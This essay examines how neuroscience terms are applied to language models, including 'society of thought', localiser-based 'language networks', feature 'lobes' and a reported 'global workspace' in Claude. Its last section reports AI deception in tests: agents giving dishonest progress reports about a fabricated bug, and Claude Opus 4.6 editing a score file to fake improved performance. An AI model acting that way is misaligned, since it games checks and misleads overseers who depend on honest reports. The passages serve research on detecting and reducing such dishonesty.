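Researchers can also describe the same kind of text without social terms. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorts the steps in a trace by type of thinking, such as applying or evaluating. Evaluation makes up 18.8% of the steps in reasoning traces but only 5.4% of those in the solutions that models write afterwards. The study compares the traces to "think-aloud processes", in which a person talks while working on a problem. In this description, the doubts and corrections come from a single thinker. "Think-aloud" is also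 a term borrowed from humans, and it suggests that the text shows what the model is doing internally, which would need separate testing.

### The case for calling it a society

Kim and colleagues base their case for the social reading partly on theories of human thought. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved for debating with other people, and Mikhail Bakhtin described thought as an internal conversation. The researchers add that DeepSeek-R1's traces are more conversational on harder problems. The perspectives in those traces also vary more than DeepSeek-V3's in extraversion and neuroticism but less in conscientiousness, a combination that research links with successful human teams. The match on conscientiousness is weaker evidence than it seems, because few passages in the solution to a maths problem could seem lazy.

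They also cite Minsky as a forerunner, but his agents are mindless, while these perspectives have personalities and expertise. Minsky used a society to explain how parts that can't reason might together produce reasoning, whereas a society of experts would start with members who can already reason.

The comparison suggests new experiments. For example, varied personas might help a model as varied members help a team. Hesse used the term "neutral analogy" for possible similarities like this one, which have been neither confirmed nor ruled out. Researchers could test it by training one model on dialogues between similar personas and another on dialogues between varied personas, with the same mistakes and corrections in both.

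In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim and colleagues say their aim is "not to take sides" on whether a reasoning trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating such a discussion. Both options assume that the model simulates a group. Their abstract refers to "multi-agent-like interactions", as does the version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, but the abstract on Google's research site has "multi-agent interactions". James Evans, one of the researchers, wrote publicly of "internal debates among simulated agents with distinct personalities and expertise".

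The Decoder's *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"* reported "arguing voices" inside the models' reasoning process. The newsletter Import AI (2026) took the study and other findings as a sign that language models are "becoming alive", meaning that they must represent the world and other minds to solve hard problems. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* warns against concluding that the models contain several personas, and mostly uses the word "Dialogue" for what the researchers measured. "Dialogue" still suggests more than one speaker, but it describes the text rather than the network.

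## Brain areas looked for inside language models

The "society of thought" began with the text that a model writes, but other researchers started with a method neuroscientists use to find areas of a living brain. They applied it to the insides of language models and named what they found after the brain areas. Neuroscientists know a good deal about those areas, so it's possible to check the comparison point by point.

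### Sentences minus non-words

Because language areas vary in position from person to person, neuroscientists find them with a functional localiser, a short test that identifies areas by what they respond to. A person in a scanner reads sentences such as "Nobody could have predicted the earthquake in this part of the country", one word at a time, and in between reads lists of pronounceable non-words, such as one that begins "u bizby acworrily midaral". *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* gives both examples and explains that both conditions involve looking at letters and reading, so subtracting the activity for non-words from the activity for sentences leaves the activity related to understanding language.

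The result is quite stable in people. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* found that six versions of the task picked out much the same areas within each person. The contrast also works for listening and in many languages, and a similar network appears in recordings of people doing no task, according to *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical*. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes a set of strongly interconnected frontal and temporal areas in the left hemisphere that are necessary for language and selective for it.

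### The same test in a language model

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words from the human test. They counted each number in the residual stream after each layer as a unit. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers therefore has 131,072 units. For each unit they calculated

t = (M₁ − M₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

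where M₁ and s₁ are the average and standard deviation of its activity for sentences, and M₂ and s₂ are the same for non-words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unit averages 0.9 for sentences and 0.5 for non-words, with standard deviations of 0.8. Its t is about 5.5. A second unit averages 3 and 2, but with standard deviations of 4, so its t is only 2.7. The first unit ranks higher because it separates the two conditions more reliably.

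The researchers called the highest-ranking units, at most 1% of the total, the model's "language network". Some units will always rank in the top 1%, even in a model with nothing like a language network, so whether the name is justified depends on the tests that followed.

The main test was ablation, in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. Removing 0.125% of the units (164 in the example above) clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations. Removing the same number of random units had little effect (0.1). With 1% of its language units removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same percentage of its other units was removed at random.

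The selected units also responded to new material much as the human network does. They were most active for ordinary sentences and less active for scrambled sentences, sentences with made-up nouns and verbs, equations, and computer code.

The researchers also used units from the models to predict recorded activity in people's language areas, but the results were less clear. Very small sets of language units predicted this activity better than random sets of the same size. With 1% of a model's units, the two kinds of set did not differ significantly on either collection of recordings.

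The random units are also a rather weak control, because AlKhamissi and colleagues drew them from the whole model, whereas the language units cluster in certain layers. Some of the damage might come from concentrating the lesion in those layers. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by spreading its lesions proportionally across the layers.

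Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, raise a more general concern about lesions that set units to zero. A unit's normal value is rarely zero, so the model may fail because it receives a vector unlike any in its training. If a few units normally have very large values, zeroing them would be especially disruptive, and a random 1% of units would miss most of them.

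### Looking for reasoning and social thinking

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localisers for two other brain networks. To find a counterpart of the multiple-demand network, which responds more to hard tasks than to easy ones, they compared hard sums (numbers from 100 to 200) with easy sums (numbers from 1 to 20). A unit that merely responds to three-digit numbers might pass this test.

The theory-of-mind network responds when people think about what others believe. Its localiser compares ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or text. In one false-belief story, a family leaves a game at 3–3 and doesn't know that it ended 5–3.

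The results were mixed. Ablating the selected units did the expected kind of damage in three of ten models for multiple demand and in four of ten for theory of mind. The study reports this plainly, but *New preprint* (2025), an announcement by the researchers' university, EPFL, says only that they "found units mirroring the brain's language, theory of mind, and multiple demand networks!"

Some of the same researchers ran a larger test in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), using 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, five of which also process images. Removing the top 1% of units did not lower scores significantly more than removing random units or the least active ones. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units lowered scores the most. On all three theory-of-mind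 benchmarks, removing the units the arithmetic localiser selected lowered scores more than removing those the theory-of-mind localiser selected.

The least active units may be a poor control, because activations can be negative, so the lowest may be far from zero. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) instead chooses control units whose response hardly differs between the two kinds of story. But the comparison between the two localisers doesn't depend on the least active units, and it's hard to call a set of units a theory-of-mind network when units chosen for arithmetic matter more to the task.

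### What "language network" adds

AlKhamissi and colleagues also use a plainer term, "language-selective units". "Language network" suggests several further properties, which their experiments support to very different degrees.

| Property of the network in the brain | Evidence in the models |
|---|---|
| It responds more to sentences than to non-words | Confirmed on new material |
| Damage to it impairs language | Confirmed, compared with random units |
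| Damage to it spares reasoning | Not found |
| Different tasks, and both reading and listening, locate the same areas | Not tested; the models had one localiser and only text |
| It occupies a particular place | Units belong to layers, but have no position within a layer |
| Its areas are strongly interconnected | Not tested |

The third row is the most important. People with damage confined to the language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. In an EPFL article, one of the researchers compares the ablated models with stroke patients who have severe language problems "while everything else is intact". But the researchers acknowledge in the study that the models show no such separation between language and other abilities. Without their language units, the models can't understand the question, so they fail at any task put to them in words.

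That doesn't prove that the same units do the reasoning. A person who can't read would also fail a written arithmetic exam. Neuroscientists can avoid this problem by giving the person a task without words, but researchers can't do that with a model that accepts only text.

In the brain, the language network handles grammar and word meaning together. Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar network in language models by finding the circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half the tasks were about linguistic form and half about reasoning or knowledge. Circuits for different language tasks had little in common, so the models had no single language network like the brain's. But when the researchers used one task's circuit to perform another task, circuits for language tasks did better on other language tasks than on reasoning tasks. The language circuits may therefore compute similar things with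 different parts.

### Better evidence for separate parts

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer division without using a localiser. The team includes Evelina Fedorenko, who developed the language localiser. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

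Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, they calculated

score = (activation for one prompt − activation for the other) × slope

where the slope measures how much the model's preference between the two answers changes with the neuron's activation. This is a quick approximation to activation patching. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

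Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. Ablating one task's neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks in its domain by 25.9% and on tasks in other domains by 2.5%. The contrast was sharper for language, at 20.4% within the domain and less than 0.5% outside it. The damaged models made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned correctly, a pattern much closer to that of the stroke patients.

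The two studies probably disagree because they looked for different things. Telling a sentence from gibberish involves nearly everything a model does with text, whereas telling "the key is" from "the keys are" involves only grammatical number. Han and colleagues' method gives a score of zero to any neuron that has the same activation for both members of a pair, even if that neuron helps to read every prompt. Their result therefore shows separation among the neurons that distinguish between answers, but it doesn't show how much of the rest of the model all the tasks share.

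The researchers ablated neurons by replacing each one's activation with its value from the other prompt in the pair. This could have exaggerated the separation, since a neuron for grammatical number may not change at all between two sums. But they got similar results when they set the neurons to zero or to their average, so the replacement method can't fully explain the separation.

Han and colleagues conclude that the models' organisation mirrors the brain's. They also acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so the assignment of tasks to brain networks is partly a hypothesis. Even tasks in the same domain shared only a minority of their top neurons, so the word "module" fits the pattern of damage better than it fits the neurons.

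### Lobes made of features

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) borrowed the name of a larger brain structure, the lobe. They studied about 16,000 features from a sparse autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to find out whether features that are active in the same texts also point in similar directions.

They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features were active in each block. One of their measures of how strongly two features go together is the phi coefficient:

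φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of blocks where both features are active, b and c are the numbers where only one of them is, and d is the number where neither is. Suppose each feature is active in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they coincide in 60, φ is (60 × 860 − 40 × 40) / 90,000, or about 0.56. If they coincide in 10, the number expected by chance, φ is 0.

A clustering program then divided the features into two or three groups using only these scores. The researchers called the groups "lobes". With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split roughly into dialogue and scientific papers.

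They had not yet used the features' directions. They next trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and compared it with classifiers trained on random directions. They also grouped the features by direction alone, and compared how well these groups matched the lobes before and after shuffling the labels. The classifier's result was 74 standard deviations above its baseline, and the match between the groupings was 954 above its own. Features that occur together lie near each other far more than chance would produce.

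Li and colleagues take this to show that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke". The tests show that occurrence and direction are linked, but not that there are borders between the lobes. If features formed a smooth gradient from code to poetry, a program set to make two groups would still divide them somewhere, and a classifier could still predict a feature's group from its direction. Random directions are also a weak baseline. An autoencoder trained on an untrained model, like those Heap and colleagues used, would show how much of the grouping comes from the text.

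A lobe of the brain is a physical part with a recognised place, whereas a cluster is whatever a grouping method returns, and the analyst often chooses how many there are. "Lobe" also suggests that damage would cause a particular loss, but Li and colleagues didn't test this by ablating any. They call their analogies "playful" and imprecise, though their abstract compares the code and mathematics lobe to the lobes seen in brain scans. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a model's neurons into 10, 15 or 20 "function modules", and the result depends heavily on which number is chosen, with a programming module in the coarsest division becoming several in the finest.

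### Modules built to match the brain

Some researchers now build brain-like divisions into their models. One example is Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, a 2026 model by AlKhamissi and others, whose training pushes its experts towards brain-like specialities. According to Han and colleagues, it reasons as well as before and is easier to interpret and steer.

In such a model, the name "social expert" describes what the designers wanted the expert to do. It's a wishful mnemonic until somebody ablates the expert and finds that social reasoning declines more than other abilities. Even that wouldn't show whether networks divide themselves this way without help, which is why Han and colleagues' result is interesting.

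Brain recordings can provide an outside check on what a module does. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reports that specialising a model in one cognitive domain makes it better at predicting activity in the matching brain system. But good prediction is weak evidence of a module's function. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' experiment, a random 1% of units predicted activity in the brain's language areas about as well as the model's language units did.

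### The case for borrowing the method

The best argument for using localisers is that neuroscientists fixed the materials and the procedure long before anyone applied them to a language model. Researchers can't adjust them until they find the units they want, and can use the same test to compare many models. The comparison with the brain also yields predictions that could turn out to be false. For example, theory-of-mind units should matter more than arithmetic units in stories about false beliefs, but Jamaa and colleagues found that they didn't. In Hesse's terms, this result moved a property out of the neutral analogy.

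Models may also help explain brains. One theory holds that the brain has specialised areas because using fewer neurons at a time saves energy. Language models aren't penalised for active neurons during training, so Han and colleagues argue that specialisation doesn't require pressure to save energy. The earlier paper *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) was more modest. It noted that models' activity predicts the human language network's responses to new sentences, but did not claim a one-to-one match.

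One objection is that the localiser controls for the wrong things. Sentences and non-words look alike to a person, but a model receives tokens, and non-words break into more and rarer ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every string to 12 tokens, which equalises the length but not how common the tokens are. The response to scrambled sentences is weaker than the response to intact ones, though both contain ordinary words, which suggests that rare tokens aren't the whole explanation. The evidence for the human language network is also disputed. Hanna and colleagues cite neuroscientists who think it relies too heavily on brain scans.

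Results can also depend on how researchers select the units. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked in 17 models for counterparts of the brain's number neurons, which respond most to one quantity and less to those above and below it. When they ranked neurons by how steadily activity rose or fell with the number, none of the top-ranked neurons fit this description. When they used a ranking that allowed for a peak in the middle, they found such neurons in every model.

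## The "global workspace" reported in Claude

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, used another, more ambitious name from neuroscience. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude has something like the brain's "global workspace", which, according to one theory, makes information conscious. The paper also calls this the "J-space". That name comes from a mathematical term and suggests nothing about minds, so comparing the two names makes it unusually easy to see what "global workspace" adds.

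### The theory behind the name

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. As Dehaene and Naccache explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), he thought of the brain as a collection of specialised processors for tasks such as seeing, speaking and moving. These processors work in parallel, without awareness and largely cut off from one another. A piece of information becomes conscious when the brain selects it and broadcasts it to all of them. Because they include the processors that produce speech, people can usually report what they are conscious of.

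Suppose a kettle whistles while someone is reading. Once the sound enters the workspace, she can say what it was, remember who wanted tea and decide to get up. The small muscle movements that keep her upright in the chair never enter the workspace.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed the theory further with Jean-Pierre Changeux. They proposed that the workspace consists of neurons with long fibres that connect distant areas of the cortex. They argue that one sign of it is "ignition", a sudden growth in brain activity about a quarter of a second after a sound or picture that is just strong enough for a person to notice. This activity spreads widely and sustains itself, while a weaker stimulus causes only local activity that soon dies away. At the threshold, the same stimulus causes ignition only some of the time.

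Anthropic invited three responses to the study and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one of these, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues reduce the theory to four conditions:

1. Modules: the system has specialised subsystems that work in parallel, each capable of sophisticated work by itself.
2. Bottleneck: these subsystems connect to a workspace with limited capacity, so something has to select what gets in.
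3. Broadcast: whatever is in the workspace goes to all the modules.
4. Selection: the present contents of the workspace influence what enters next, which lets it organise a task with several steps.

The theory concerns what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness in 1995. Information is conscious in this sense if a person can use it in reasoning, action and speech. Block distinguished this from phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, such as what it is like to feel pain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache expect that no separate question about experience will remain once scientists have explained access in enough detail, while other researchers think that one could exist without the other. Some readers will therefore take the name "global workspace" to imply much more than others will.

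### The Jacobian lens

Neuroscientists usually test whether a person is conscious of something by asking. Gurnee and colleagues accordingly looked for representations that dispose a model to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. They measured how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the stream after the last layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the stream's vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the vector after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of slopes. Each slope is how much one number in the final vector changes per small increase in one number in the earlier vector. The researchers averaged these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts.

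To read a vector h from layer ℓ, they calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm rescales the vector and W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token. The lens replaces all the layers after ℓ with one average effect. Its output is a ranked list of tokens, such as "spider" followed by "web".

The averaging is meant to exclude directions that promote a word only in special circumstances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding direction A to the stream raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of three contexts, while adding direction B raises it by 6 in one context and lowers it by 3 in each of the other two. A's average effect is 2 and B's is 0, so only A would count towards "spider" in the lens.

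This gives every token in the vocabulary one direction per layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions in the stream, so unrestricted combinations of these vectors could produce nearly any vector. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the stream.

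### Swapping a spider for an ant

The model must work out that the animal is a spider to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8", but the lens lists it in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the stream lay along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the stream unchanged. The model then answered "6".

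On 50 prompts with one hidden step, such swaps produced the new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the hidden concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the "spider" vector worked only because it also contained some of "8".

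A second experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than other parts of the stream that represent the same concept. For each hidden concept, the researchers averaged the stream over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the resulting pattern into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and used each part for swaps in 90 prompts.

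| What the researchers swapped | Trials that gave the new answer |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The part of the pattern in the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The part in the J-space typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the pattern's variance but had a much larger effect than the rest. Most of the effect of the rest also depended on changes in the J-space. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the J-space contributes to reasoning, because both parts belong to the representation of the same concept.

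The theory also requires many processes to use the same information. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to fit China. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds a question about currency and argues that if each question used a separate copy of the country, the swap would have changed at most one answer. But the researchers made the swap at every position and across a band of layers, so it would have changed several copies at once if they all used the same direction. The result shows that different computations share a format, but they might still read from different copies.

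A larger test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with 16 kinds of question. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 53% at double strength. It failed mostly where the original concept was weak in the lens, especially for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that the lens misses.

### Continuing in Spanish after the swap

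According to the theory, practised tasks don't need the brain's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language such as Spanish, without naming the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and still detected a French sentence inserted in the text. The results were similar across eight passages.

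"Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often in all four tasks, so the lens alone could not have shown which tasks depended on it. But the swap was applied to the question, and a model that continues a passage can also pick up the language from the passage itself. That could explain the fluent Spanish without any division between practised and deliberate tasks.

A test with line lengths avoids this problem. Language models that continue text in short lines keep track of how many characters a line contains. When the model only had to continue the text, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. It had evidently used the count in a form that the lens doesn't detect. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared, and a swap that replaced the forties with the sixties changed the answer from "46" to "65". The same swap made no difference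 when the model was only continuing the text, though in that case there was almost nothing to swap.

The researchers then removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, over a band of layers, and tested the model on 14 tasks. They spared the vectors for words the intact model was about to produce. Even the strongest version of the ablation hardly affected scores on multiple-choice exams, judgements of sentiment or grammar, or questions whose answers appear in a given text. It lowered scores on summaries, translation, sonnets and quiz questions to well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5, and scores on two-step reasoning to close to zero. Anthropic's summary describes this as deleting the J-space "entirely", but about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, and the researchers removed only ten.

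Gurnee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a division between flexible and automatic processing. Results on school mathematics problems give this some support, because the ablation did less harm when the model wrote out its steps and so had less to carry internally. But in the tasks where performance held up, the answer was also in the prompt or came from a short list of options, while most of the tasks where it fell required the model to produce words the prompt did not supply. The ablation may have made those words harder to produce, since J-lens vectors are by definition directions that promote words, and the researchers spared only the most likely next tokens, not words needed later. Testing the model on quiz questions with and without a list of answers would help to separate the two explanations.

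The researchers also suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as independent of the J-space. Automatic tasks would then survive the ablation by definition, so the result could no longer support the comparison with the brain. The researchers admit they can't yet predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

### Features claimed and features disclaimed

The title says that these representations "form a global workspace", but the text is more careful about which features of the theory apply.

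| Feature of the brain's workspace, according to the theory | Position of Gurnee and colleagues on Claude |
|---|---|
| People can report its contents | Claimed |
| People can bring something to mind on purpose | Claimed, though the control is imperfect |
| It serves deliberate reasoning more than routine tasks | Claimed |
| It holds little at a time | Claimed |
| Many processes use its contents | Claimed, within one pass through the layers |
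| It connects separate, encapsulated modules | Disclaimed, for lack of evidence of such modules |
| Recurrent loops broadcast its contents back to the modules | Disclaimed; a transformer has no direct equivalent |
| Contents enter by sharp, competitive ignition | Left open |

The evidence for deliberate control comes from tasks such as asking Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. The lens listed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". A concept appeared less often when Claude was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when it was given no instruction. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to people who think of a white bear because somebody told them not to. A simpler explanation is that naming a concept in the prompt activates it, and the researchers found that just mentioning a concept could activate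 it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it.

The workspace's capacity depends on what one counts. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, but a single word can activate several related ones. After "shark", for example, the lens lists "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at a time, and one or two in any layer. Butlin and colleagues add that the lens would miss concepts that have no single-token name. "Prompt injection", for instance, appears as two separate words. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than 25.

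### From "workspace" to "motor" layers and "broadcast heads"

The researchers named other parts of the network to match the workspace. They numbered the layers from 0 to 100 by depth and called those from about 38 to 92 the workspace. They called the layers before it "sensory" and those after it "motor".

"Motor" has a fairly clear basis, because in the last layers the lens mostly lists the token the model is about to produce. But Gurnee and colleagues chose the boundary between workspace and motor layers after looking at the data, and they say they have no principled definition of the difference between the two kinds of representation. The evidence for "sensory" is weaker, because lens readouts from the early layers are mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers lack suitable content or the lens fails to find it.

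"Broadcast heads" are the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that copy J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully from one position to another. As with the units of the "language network", there will always be a top 1%, so the selection alone doesn't show that these heads are unusual. When the researchers chose heads in the same way for other kinds of direction, including rotated copies of the J-lens vectors, those heads scored clearly lower.

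The researchers also tested what the broadcast heads do. They told the model that somebody might have inserted a thought into its activity, added the J-lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" while it read the prompt, and asked what it detected. The model named the inserted concept in up to 54% of trials, but in only 9% after they ablated the broadcast heads. Ablating random heads from the same layers did not reduce the rate. The heads therefore help carry information that the model later reports. "Broadcast" implies more, because in global workspace theory it means sending the same information to every module, and nobody has identified the modules. "Relay heads" would describe the same measurements.

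### Tests proposed by the theory's developers

Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark in consciousness research. They discussed it several times with Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team in late May and early June 2026, while it was still in progress, and some of its experiments answer their questions. They have an interest in their own theory, and Dehaene acknowledges he used Claude Opus 4.8 to help write the first draft of the commentary. But their suggestions were specific enough that the results could have contradicted the theory.

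One suggested test for ignition was to show a model something ambiguous. The researchers blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the stream's vector changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to its value for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

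The theory predicts this kind of result, but the switch appeared in the whole vector, not just the part in the J-space. The J-space part did become sharp somewhat sooner. The comparison with the brain is also inexact, because a person at the threshold responds differently to repetitions of the same stimulus, while the model's two kinds of response occurred across different sentences. Dehaene and Naccache still list ignition among the features that nobody has fully demonstrated in Claude.

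Their second proposal came from conditioning experiments. If a tone overlaps with the puff of air or shock that follows it, an animal or person can learn the connection without conscious access. According to Dehaene and Naccache, learning requires conscious access if a second or two passes between the two. Lindsey designed an equivalent for Claude, in which any sequence that begins with "violin" ends with "river", with a varying number of other words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made it harder for Claude to predict the last word across long gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent.

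In a third test, the researchers asked the model either to name or to avoid a concept that a passage implied, such as France in a description of croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They ablated the concept's J-lens vector in the early or the late workspace layers. Ablating it in the late layers made the model less likely to produce the word under either instruction. Ablating it in the early layers hardly changed naming, but the model failed to avoid the word about five times as often. If the vector only promoted its word, removing it should have made avoidance easier.

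Dehaene and Naccache also list differences that remain despite the experimental results. A transformer has no activity of its own between inputs, and conversations don't change its weights, so it forms no lasting memory of events. It also has no body. They expect dedicated neurons to form the workspace in the brain, while the J-space consists of directions through the same units that carry everything else.

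### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that the name "global workspace" combines. Most of these researchers work at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious.

- Certain representations are available for report and flexible reasoning (a privileged set).
- These representations belong together, for example because shared mechanisms control what enters and what happens next (a privileged stream).
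- The stream also has the features that the theory describes, including modules and global broadcast (a workspace).

They think the study strongly supports the first claim. They find suggestive evidence for the second in the apparent limit on capacity, the broadcast heads and the way one step of reasoning leads to another. In the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, the lens listed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. But the representations used for arithmetic and those used for creative writing might work by unrelated mechanisms and share little except a connection with words. The lens would find both and put them in the same J-space.

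The lens may also select for directions that are influential. Gurnee and colleagues report that the next layer's neurons amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and they take this as evidence of broadcasting. But the lens finds directions that strongly affect the model's later output, and Butlin and colleagues point out that such directions should tend to have large effects inside the network too. Comparisons with random directions or rotated copies of J-lens vectors don't rule out this explanation, because neither needs to have any special influence on the output. A closer control would use directions with an equally large average effect on the final layer but no connection with particular words.

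Despite these doubts, Butlin and colleagues don't object to the term "global workspace". They think some of the missing features are peculiar to humans, and they note that scientists dispute whether even the human brain has the kind of modules the theory describes. Their distinction would let a writer say "privileged set" now and save "global workspace" until there is stronger evidence.

### The "cognitive space" in Qwen

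Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. He finds the evidence overwhelming that Claude stores intermediate results in a "cognitive space", which he also calls a "working memory". He considers the analogy with a global workspace the least interesting of the study's claims and takes no strong position on it.

Nanda gives a different argument for the cognitive space. To calculate (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down, a model has to represent 7 somewhere between the input and the answer. If many computations can produce or use a concept, it's efficient for the model to give that concept a consistent direction. On this argument, anyone could have expected hidden steps and shared formats without a theory of consciousness. The argument doesn't explain why directions tied to words should reveal these steps so well, which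 Nanda finds surprising. "Working memory" is also a name for a human faculty, but unlike "global workspace", it doesn't imply modules or consciousness.

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with public weights. He says they replicated the core claims, but the individual results varied.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept changes what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
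| Instructions change what the lens lists | Moderate success |
| Layers fall into distinct blocks | Similar, but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Translation across languages | Replicated |
| Facts that need a hidden step | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Rhymes planned in advance | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The fifth row matters most. In Claude, hidden concepts had a greater effect than answers in earlier layers, which was the reason for thinking that "spider" did more than bring "8" along with it. In Qwen, answers had the greater effect. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. He also suspects that the failures in rhyme and arithmetic came from a weaker model or from mistakes in the replication. These explanations are plausible, but for now the evidence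 that the J-space carries hidden steps of reasoning comes mostly from Claude.

Qwen's vocabulary contains single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and the lens listed these after ambiguous sentences, including puns and lines of verse. English tokens might not have revealed this pattern. Steering the model away from the Chinese tokens made it miss more of the puns and rhymes, although ablating them had little effect. The contents of a J-space therefore depend partly on which phrases the vocabulary's designers made into tokens.

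### What the name made people test and infer

The strongest argument for the name is the experiments it prompted. A name like "J-space" would not have led anyone to look for ignition or adapt a conditioning experiment. In Hesse's terms, these were parts of the neutral analogy, and researchers have begun to test them. Dehaene and Naccache argue that rival theories of consciousness would have given less concrete guidance.

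Gurnee and colleagues also used the comparison to design a training method. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, training it to say different things when interrupted should change its behaviour even when nobody interrupts. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone paused a task and asked for them. They then placed it in tasks where an agent had fabricated a software bug, and asked it for a progress report without pausing for reflection. Its average dishonesty, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 J-lens vectors related to ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22, but left the model without this training at 0.25.

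The method worked, and the ablation is good evidence that the new behaviour depended on those vectors. The result doesn't particularly support the full workspace theory, because the prediction requires only a link between what a model is disposed to say and how it behaves. Nanda similarly says that various theories could have motivated the same experiment.

Readers may mistake the lens's output for a record of thoughts. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, and Anthropic writes that this "reveals its intentions". The strength of this reverse inference depends on how often the lens lists "manipulation" when a model edits numbers honestly. The word can also mean ordinary handling of data.

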